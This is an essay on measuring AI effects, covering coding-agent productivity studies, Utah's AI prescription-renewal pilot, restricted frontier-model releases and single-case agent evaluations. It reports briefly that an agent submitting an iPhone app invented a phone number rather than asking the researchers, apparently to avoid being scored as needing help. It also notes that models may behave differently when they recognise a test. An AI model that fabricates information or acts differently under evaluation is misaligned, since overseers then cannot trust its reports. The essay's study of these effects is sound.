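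The paper's headline comparison of 180% more commits against 30% more releases somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The 180% includes the work of autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers calculated no release effect for them. For autocomplete and interactive agents together, the increases are about 140% for commits and 30% for releases.

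The percentages are also averages over developers, not changes in total output. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The averages probably overstate the growth in total output here, because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

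The researchers could calculate a percentage gain in releases only for people who had released something in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the adopters of agents. The figure therefore excludes anyone who published a first app thanks to AI. App store data partly fill this gap. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores.

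Demirer and colleagues think that human work such as reviewing code and preparing releases limits the gains. The company in He's study offers some support for this. Its pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company's chosen measure of success counted the extra output but did not account for the drop in human review.

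He and colleagues considered whether developers had met their target by splitting work into smaller pieces. They found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. This is good evidence against splitting, but it doesn't show that each pull request achieved more. He and colleagues acknowledge that AI may simply write longer code, and in Demirer's data, AI inflates lines of code more than any other outcome.

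### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Another approach does without a comparison group. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and made two guesses about each one: how long a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The time saved is then

saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

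Claude's guesses implied that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

Any error in Claude's guesses affects the estimated time saving. Suppose a user spent 18 minutes on a task with AI, and Claude guesses it would have taken 90 minutes without it, a saving of 80%. If the task would really have taken 45 minutes, the saving was 60%. If it would have taken 18, there was no saving. Random errors partly cancel out over many conversations, but a general tendency to guess too high does not.

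Anthropic tested Claude's guesses by rewording the question. Guesses from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but this shows only that Claude is consistent. Anthropic also compared the guesses with the recorded times for 1,000 real software tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with recorded times was 0.46 for Claude's guesses and 0.67 for the developers' own estimates.

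A correlation would be the same if Claude had doubled every guess, so it can't show that the 80% is right. Anthropic found that Claude tended to guess too high, especially for short tasks. The test was harder than reading a conversation, since Claude saw only a title and description of each task. But it covered only software tasks, and only Claude's estimates of how long they take without AI. Anthropic had no record of the time users spent checking or repairing Claude's work after the conversation ended, so it says its figures probably overstate the gains. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved its estimate of the productivity effect to allow for tasks at which Claude fails.

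METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses activity records instead of a guess to estimate how long people spent working with AI. It covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. METR counted the ten-minute periods in which each person typed at least one message, then asked GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

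METR compared GPT-5's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI with 34 estimates by its staff. The two sets typically differed by a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's estimates were usually longer. If GPT-5's estimates were two or three times too long, an apparent threefold speed-up would really be a 1.5-fold speed-up or none at all. The staff estimates were also guesses, and developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed even after finishing the work.

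Even an accurate guess doesn't show which tasks people would have done without AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The method records nine hours saved. But if she would never have built it by hand, she has spent an extra hour and gained a dashboard that may or may not have been worth the time. In METR's check, one person would not have done 3.5 of 8 pieces of work without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. Anthropic's employees estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

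Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. METR calls its figures a "soft upper bound" on the real gain, which seems right. The figures are still useful for ruling out extreme claims, such as a hundredfold speed-up.

### Effects on people who don't use the tool

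Difference-in-differences assumes that the tool doesn't affect the non-adopters, but in an office it often will. Suppose the adopters in the first example send their colleagues so much AI-written work to review that the non-adopters finish 8.5 projects instead of 9. The estimated benefit to the adopters rises from 2 to 2.5, even though they finish no more projects than before. If the adopters instead share useful AI-written scripts and the non-adopters finish 9.5, the estimate falls to 1.5. Both could easily have happened at He's company, where the average reviewer's load doubled.

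The gap will also widen if the adopters take over the routine tasks and leave the slow ones to their colleagues, even if the company produces no more than before.

Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing whole teams or companies, because most spillovers then stay within a group. This makes the sample much smaller, since a company with 564 developers may have only a few dozen teams. Competition between companies can be harder to deal with. If a developer's new app takes users from existing apps, she will look more successful in her own records even though total app use stays the same.

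### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In a *sensitivity analysis*, a researcher works out how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn the result. In the first example, the estimate of 2 projects would be entirely wrong if the adopters would have gained 3 projects without AI, instead of 1. If the gap between the two groups had never moved by more than half a project in earlier quarters, an unrecorded cause would have to move it at least four times as far as it had ever moved before. If the gap often moved by 2, the estimate would be very weak evidence that AI had an effect.

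We can also test a particular suspect:

bias = effect of the hidden cause on output × difference in how common it is

Suppose a new manager adds 4 projects a quarter. New managers could explain the whole estimate of 2 projects only if the share of teams with a new manager were 50 percentage points higher among adopters than among non-adopters. Staff records would probably show whether it was.

He and colleagues checked one possible cause of the rise in pull requests other than AI, longer working time. Developers were active on about 10% more days a month after adopting AI, which accounts for about a third of the immediate rise. People may have adopted AI just as they began to work harder, or AI may have made it easier to do a little work on a day off. We should subtract that third from the effect of AI only if the first explanation is right.

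For results in the form of a risk ratio (RR), epidemiologists often report an *E-value*:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If users of a tool are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to finish a project on time, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. To explain away the whole result, an unmeasured cause would have to be at least 2.4 times as common among users and also make finishing on time at least 2.4 times as likely. It could be weaker in one respect if it were stronger in the other. For a ratio of 1.1, the E-value is only about 1.4, and a difference in motivation could plausibly be that strong. The formula doesn't show whether such a cause exists.

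For a more concrete estimate of the bias from hidden differences between adopters and other developers, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to tools without AI. Developers who paid for GitHub Pro, a subscription that had no AI features, had a burst of activity but no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits in the long run. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that the bias could contribute. Subtracting all of it from the 109% gain for interactive agents would still leave a large effect on commits. A bias of the same size would eliminate the 20% gain in releases, although they found that the non-AI tools had much smaller effects than the AI tools on every outcome.

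## What is learned by giving chosen users a system before it is proven?

He and Demirer studied tools that almost any programmer could use. A developer or regulator can instead give a limited number of people access to a system that is still unproven, and decide beforehand what to record about them. Doctors have given patients unapproved drugs this way for decades.

### Expanded access to drugs

US rules allow expanded access to an unapproved drug for patients who have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also conclude that the potential benefit justifies the risk and that supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed for its approval. The patient's doctor applies, an ethics board reviews the plan, and the company has to agree to supply the drug. The FDA allows more than 99% of the requests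 it receives.

Since 2018, the Right to Try Act has let patients with a life-threatening disease seek an experimental drug directly from the company, without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. The patients must have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed an initial safety trial and still be in development.

The two routes produce very different data, and Right to Try adds very little evidence. Expanded access requires quick reports to the FDA of serious unexpected side effects, and a doctor who treats a single patient must also send the agency a written summary of the results. Under Right to Try, the company only has to send a yearly summary of doses, patients, uses and known serious side effects, so nobody has to report whether the patients got better. The law also stops the FDA from counting bad outcomes against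 the drug, unless the agency decides they are critical to judging its safety or the company asks it to consider them.

Regulators have occasionally approved a drug mainly on data from expanded access. In 2015, the FDA approved uridine triacetate, an antidote for overdoses of certain chemotherapy drugs. About 96% of 135 treated patients survived, compared with 4 of 25 people in older case reports who had received only supportive care. Doctors may be more likely to write up a death than a recovery, so the older survival rate is probably too low, but it would have to be far too low to explain the whole gap. In 2022, the agency approved alpelisib for a group of rare disorders that cause abnormal growths, based on the medical records of people who had received it early. The growths shrank by at least a fifth in 10 of 37 patients, and such growths seldom shrink without treatment.

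Critics of early access worry that it makes trials harder to run, because few people will join a trial that might not give them a drug they can get anyway. Their best example is convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who have recovered from Covid-19. More than 70,000 Americans had received it through an expanded access programme by late August 2020. The programme had no untreated group, so researchers compared about 3,000 recipients by the level of antibodies in their plasma. Within 30 days, 22% of those given plasma rich in antibodies had died, compared with 30% of those given plasma with few. But in RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, 24% of each group died. Randomly assigning 10,000 of the American patients in the same way would have been enough to detect a fall in deaths from 24% to 21%.

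Supporters reply that many of these patients are too ill for a trial or live too far from one, so treating them takes nobody away from research. Treating them also provides information on people whom trials leave out. A death under expanded access rarely ends a drug's development, though companies sometimes fear it will. An FDA review of ten years of requests found that side effects seen under expanded access had led the agency to pause only 2 of about 1,000 drug development programmes.

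Both sides are partly right, because the harm to a trial depends on who gets access. A programme does little harm if it admits only people who can't join a trial, but one open to everybody competes with the trial for patients. Most plasma recipients were ordinary hospital patients who could have been in a trial.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their current medicine and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The system checks a national database of prescriptions, then either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and can't start a treatment or change a dose.

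This is a restricted release, but its justification differs from that of expanded access. Someone who needs more blood-pressure pills can usually get them from a doctor, so few of these patients would meet the FDA's test. The pilot's main potential benefit is convenience, along with better access for people without a regular doctor.

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for prescription renewals for 12 months, provided the company follows an agreed safety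 plan. Patients keep the right to sue.

Oversight loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement sets one threshold of 250 patients for all the drugs together, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Some press coverage describes a stricter test. ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* reports that physicians must approve the first 250 decisions in each category of drugs, but the agreement has no such rule.

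The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Physicians were still doing so in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

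### Is the agreement rate 91% or 97%?

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescription renewal pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, while Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97%. Both figures are correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the first physician to review a case agreed with the AI 91% of the time. If that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of all cases.

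Per 100 requests, the first physician's verdicts look like this.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The bottom right shows 9 referrals that the first physician thought overcautious and 6 renewals for which the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The first physician therefore agreed with the AI's decision on about 85% of all requests, which is lower than both figures reported in the press. The second physician agreed with the AI on about 4 of the 6 renewals.

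The 97% is the weaker measure because the second review could only raise it. If the first physician approved a case, it already counted as agreement, so another physician's doubts couldn't lower the figure.

The gap between the two figures only partly reflects the disagreement one would expect between reviewers, which is the explanation Fierce Healthcare gives. If doubts were random, a second physician would have shared about 9% of the first physician's doubts. The published figures imply about a third, so some of these cases probably did have something missing.

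Neither press report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 recommended renewals and both physicians had doubts about 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

"Agreement" can also mean different things. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited an earlier study, partly by its own founders, in which its AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes a study of another company's system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, in which the AI's recommendations matched the physician's in only 56.8% of 461 visits. The gap could easily come from how strictly the researchers defined a match. The Cedars-Sinai researchers also had the AI's advice rated for quality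 where it differed from the physician's, which is more useful than the match rate because the physician may have been wrong.

### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians check 250 patients' renewals and find no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12,000 serious errors per million renewals. If they also found none among the 1,000 patients in phase two, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

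These limits apply to all the drugs taken together. If a tenth of the patients take blood thinners, phase one will include 25 of them, and finding no errors in that group would only show that the error rate for blood thinners is below about 11%. The version in ICT&health, with 250 decisions in each category, would have been a much better test of the riskier drugs. Repeat customers add little evidence. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, but three renewals for one patient rely on the same medical history, so they aren't three independent tests.

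Early access also did little to identify the riskiest drugs on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns in public comments on the choice of drugs. If 1% of patients take flecainide, phase one would include two or three people taking it, far too few to reveal a rare but dangerous reaction.

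The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a licensed practitioner had authorised every prescription in that period, so the absence of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and a practitioner working together, and only weak evidence about the AI alone. The disagreements between the AI and practitioners are more informative about the AI itself. Doctronic graded the reported disagreements by medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

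The system may also change between phases. Physicians found 31% of the referrals overcautious, so the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare. If it does, the system tested on the first 250 patients will have been more cautious than the one that later works alone. The state could restart the count after any change that makes approvals more likely.

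Monthly spot checks in phase three will often miss rare errors. If 2 of a month's 2,000 renewals contain a serious error, a random check of 10% will miss both 81% of the time. The same number of checks would find more serious errors if physicians reviewed every renewal for blood thinners and very few for allergy pills. Analysts could still calculate an overall error rate by weighting each checked case. If physicians checked one in fifty cases in a group, for example, each checked case would count fifty times.

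### When reviewers see the answer first

The physicians in Utah reviewed a recommendation that the AI had already made. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to move towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In a mammogram-reading experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when an AI's suggestion was correct. When the researchers made the suggestion wrong, the figure fell to about 45%. Less experienced radiologists did considerably worse.

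Anchoring makes an AI system look better because reviewers who see its recommendation miss errors they would otherwise catch. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends renewal in 10 of every 100 cases it approves. Physicians who read the files without seeing its recommendation would object to 8 of them, so the agreement rate would be 92%. If seeing the recommendation leads them to miss half of those 8, agreement rises to 96%, even though the AI is no more accurate.

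To prevent this, physicians can record their own decision before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but the state would need it for only a random share of cases. The company or the state could also test the reviewers by planting errors, as outsiders could test a grader.

Neither method would fix another weakness of the Utah data, which is that physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, a physician who reviewed the file independently might still approve the renewal. To find such errors, somebody has to re-interview a random sample of patients or check their files against their full medical records. Utah officials moved partway towards this in May, when they recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their electronic health records or accept a free video appointment, and record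 the reasons of those who decline. The records will help with patients who agree, but those who decline may well be the ones with no regular doctor and the least complete history.

### Who applies and what happens to them

In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that patients have to start the request themselves, have internet access and photograph a label, which could exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. They also pay a $4 fee (Healthesystems, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot*, 2026).

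This bias could make the system look safer or less safe than it would be for everyone. People who manage all this may also be good at describing their symptoms, which would make the system look safer. But the pilot may also attract people who have gone years without a check-up, and they could be at higher risk than the average patient. The state could find out which by comparing the applicants' ages, drugs and medical histories with those of everyone in Utah who takes the same drugs. It could then reweight the results for any differences in the records.

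Follow-up is incomplete as well. Doctronic has to tell the state about complaints and about harm to patients "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with kidney trouble two months after a renewal may never mention it to the company. Suppose 200 people get a 90-day renewal, 120 come back for another, and 3 of those 120 (2.5%) report a side effect. If 12 of the 80 who didn't return had stopped taking the drug because of side effects, the real figure is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. Contacting everyone at 90 days, or asking permission at the start to check their pharmacy and hospital records, would remove most of this error.

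The final problem is that most of the data come from Doctronic. Its own physicians did the reviews in the first five months, and the company writes the monthly reports. On its website, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises an AI "with the authority to renew prescriptions without a physician in the loop", although the pilot had not reached that stage by October.

Outside scrutiny has improved since the launch. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in a medical journal, criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for the release of Doctronic's findings. By the summer, the state had published the five-month results and begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians still wants the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they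 are safe and effective. An outside reviewer would be most useful if they chose which cases to examine and could read the original conversations, because otherwise they could only check the company's summary.

In a newer Utah pilot, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This makes the reviews more independent, but physicians check fewer prescriptions in advance, only those for the first 100 patients. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That risk is easier to accept for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

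### Restricted releases of frontier models

AI developers sometimes restrict access to a model because they think it is too dangerous for general use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about a dozen large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also gave access to about 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak, through which it is widening access to models with looser restrictions on security work.

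Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave details of only a few because most of the others had not yet been repaired. Each flaw that the software's maintainers have confirmed is excellent evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic's choice of users does not weaken this evidence, because a flaw exists regardless of who found it.

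It is much harder to say how much the model helped, because the participants had skilled security staff, a strong reason to look and subsidised use of the model. To measure this, we would need to know how many flaws the same people would have found in the same time with an older model. A total of thousands of flaws also leaves out how much code the model examined and how many of its reports were false alarms, which could take maintainers days to rule out.

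A restricted release also can't show how often the public would misuse a model. The developer admits organisations because it trusts them, which excludes the people most likely to cause harm. Even a perfect record among 50 chosen organisations would be almost no guide to misuse among millions of anonymous users. Safety testers with early access, such as Apollo Research, look for problems in the model itself, but their conclusions are limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

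Uplift could be measured more fairly without denying any participant the new model. Each participant could randomly split its programs into two similar halves and, for a month, search one with the new model and the other with the previous model, using equal staff time. Experts who don't know which model produced a report would judge whether the flaw was real. After the month, the participant would search the second half with the new model too. Some serious flaws would stay open for a month longer, so the most critical programs should get the new model at once and stay out of the comparison.

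### A lottery for scarce places

None of Utah's reviews can show whether the pilot makes patients healthier, because nobody knows what the same patients would have done without it. Some would have seen a doctor, some got an emergency refill from a pharmacist, and others gone without. The state says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet and plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

Those measurements will need a comparison group. If more people apply than the pilot can take, a lottery for places could provide one, as it could when a hospital introduces a tool ward by ward. In 2008, about 90,000 people signed up for a limited number of places in Oregon's public health insurance scheme. The state drew names, and economists compared the winners with the losers for years afterwards.

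Suppose 2,000 people in Utah apply for 1,000 places. Three months later, pharmacy records show that 78% of the winners and 70% of the losers still have a supply of their medicine. The offer of a place has therefore raised the share by 8 percentage points, and with groups this large, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be luck. If only 80% of the winners actually used the AI and none of the losers did, the effect on those who used it is

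8 / 0.8 = 10 percentage points

Evaluators should compare all the winners with all the losers before making the adjustment, because winners who use the AI may be more motivated than those who don't. The adjustment assumes that winning a place made no difference to winners who didn't use the AI.

The lottery also deals with one objection to early access, because people who want the system have to enter the trial to get it. They have little reason to refuse, since losing leaves them no worse off, and the state could promise losers a place after three months. The phases limit the number of places, which software alone would not do, because physicians can review only so many renewals in advance. Utah's agreement already limits phase one to 250 patients.

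A lottery doesn't remove the other biases. It includes only people who applied, so it can't show what would happen to patients who would never use an app. The state would have to follow the losers as closely as the winners, preferably through pharmacy and hospital records that don't depend on Doctronic. And 2,000 people are far too few to compare rare harms between the two groups.

For models that find security flaws, a lottery would be acceptable only among organisations the developer already trusts. It would also tend to understate the benefit, because when a winner repairs a flaw in a widely used program, the losers who use that program become safer too, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

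## What can a single case establish?

One well-documented success is enough to show that a system can do something, at least under the conditions of that attempt. A failure is harder to interpret. If Claude Mythos Preview searches a program for security flaws and finds none, the program may have had none, or the person running the search may have written poor instructions, chosen the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

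A single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, does not show how often the system would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%.

### Why test an agent only once?

Researchers usually test AI agents on benchmarks, large sets of tasks that a computer can grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can make agents look better or worse than they are.

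Benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability because a developer can train it on any kind of task that is precise enough to grade automatically. Test questions also leak into training data, and benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent can fail a task it is able to do when, for example, a website asks it to prove that it is human. Nobody can step in each time this happens across hundreds of tasks, or spend thousands of dollars on every attempt.

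Open-world evaluations are meant to fill this gap. Kapoor and colleagues describe them by five features:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live websites, services or customers.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a handful.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs.

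An evaluation doesn't need all five. One of their examples is an agent playing a Pokémon game, which involves no real-world setting at all.

The aim is to find the best an agent can do with enough money and some help, because something that works only under good conditions today may soon be common. One success can be enough for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the method is poor at most other things. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do, so researchers can't use the results to rank models. Judging the work takes experts and a lot of time. If people helped, it may be unclear how much of the result was the agent's own. The internet also keeps changing, so an agent that succeeds next year may have found instructions that someone posted in the meantime.

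### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than in the programming. The agent had to obtain the right certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete Apple's questionnaires and deal with its reviewers.

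The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer for days at a time. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of their time and $50, and they did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $991, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

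People had to step in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to either Apple's rules, such as a block on simulated clicks when someone approves a login, or a crash of OpenClaw. In the fifth, which was avoidable, the agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it already had.

The agent made another mistake, which the count of interventions doesn't include. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers. The researchers didn't notice until they analysed the logs. They had told the agent that they were testing it and would judge it on how often it needed unnecessary help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number.

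The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

This run is strong evidence that an agent could get a simple app through Apple's review in early 2026 with very little help. The researchers thought that was enough to warn Apple about spam four weeks before they published. They were right, even without a success rate, because a spammer can afford many failures. If each submission cost $25 and one in twenty were approved, an approved app would cost $500, plus whatever the spammer spent on checking for replies. A company that wanted an agent to handle its releases would need a far higher success rate, and one run is very weak evidence about whether an agent could achieve it.

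### Was the compiler a success?

A *compiler* translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written one for the C programming language. He wrote that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections.

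People disagreed sharply about what this meant. Some saw months of expert work done in days, while others pointed out that a competent engineer would have written a much better compiler. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues mention a complaint that the compiler failed out of the box on "hello world", the short program that beginners write first. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was "generally impressed".

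Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusion about what the project was meant to show. It was good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software fit for everyday use. Someone looking for evidence of the second claim would naturally be disappointed.

This is a little unfair to Carlini. He wrote that he wanted to find the limit of what models could "just barely achieve", and he listed the compiler's faults himself. The compiler relied on an existing one, GCC, for one part of starting up Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations switched off. But he did not say beforehand how good the compiler had to be for the experiment to count as a success, so readers applied their own standards.

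Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but he says he spent most of his effort designing the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he set up a system that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could look for different bugs. The experiment therefore shows what agents could do with an expert designing the tests and a working compiler to compare against, but most new software has no such reference to check it against.

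### When the agent fails

A later CRUX experiment had a less flattering result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables differ from what it expects. An agent worked on each question for six days, and the authors of the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. (Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation", a term that Chou and colleagues use for something different.)

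The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Like the iPhone app, this part of the result is evidence that an ability exists.

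Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' early ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

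On their own, two failures in two attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%. These failures are more informative because Kirgis and colleagues checked several other explanations for them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little money | Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget for the model unspent |
| Too little time | Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours |
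| Faulty software | A bug forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, but the papers had similar faults |
| The wrong model | GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions |
| Unfair reviewers | The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either |

Some of these explanations remain possible. GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money with almost 100 hours left, so a larger budget might have helped it. Nobody tested the AI reviewer on a good paper, so it may reject everything. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Two-thirds of the collaborators thought that inadequate agent software might explain a failure. The researchers also had evidence that software matters, because GPT-5.3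 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively in an early pilot, which shows little about its ability to do research. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits that model's ability to do AI research.

Reading the logs added a lot. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say the team spent over a hundred hours on them. They found the same habits in every run, particularly giving up on good ideas too soon. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, although deciding what counts as giving up too soon is a matter of judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate, and acknowledge that this could have affected how they ran and interpreted the study. They have released the expert reviews and one of the two agents' logs so that others can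 check. (The paper behind the other was still unpublished.)

The experiment is fairly good evidence that these particular agents, as set up in mid-2026, were much better at the engineering than at the research. It doesn't show that no agent could have done the research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models and more papers.

### The attempts nobody reports

Suppose an agent succeeds at a difficult task 5% of the time, and 20 people each try it once. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there's a 64% chance of at least one success. If one person succeeds and writes an article about it, while the other 19 assume they did something wrong and don't report their failures, readers see one attempt and one success, and may conclude that the agent usually works.

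If the successful attempt had been the only one, we could rule out success rates below 5%. If it was one of 20, we can rule out only rates below about 0.26%. The agent's logs of that attempt would be identical in both cases, so even a detailed account of it can't replace knowing how many other attempts there were.

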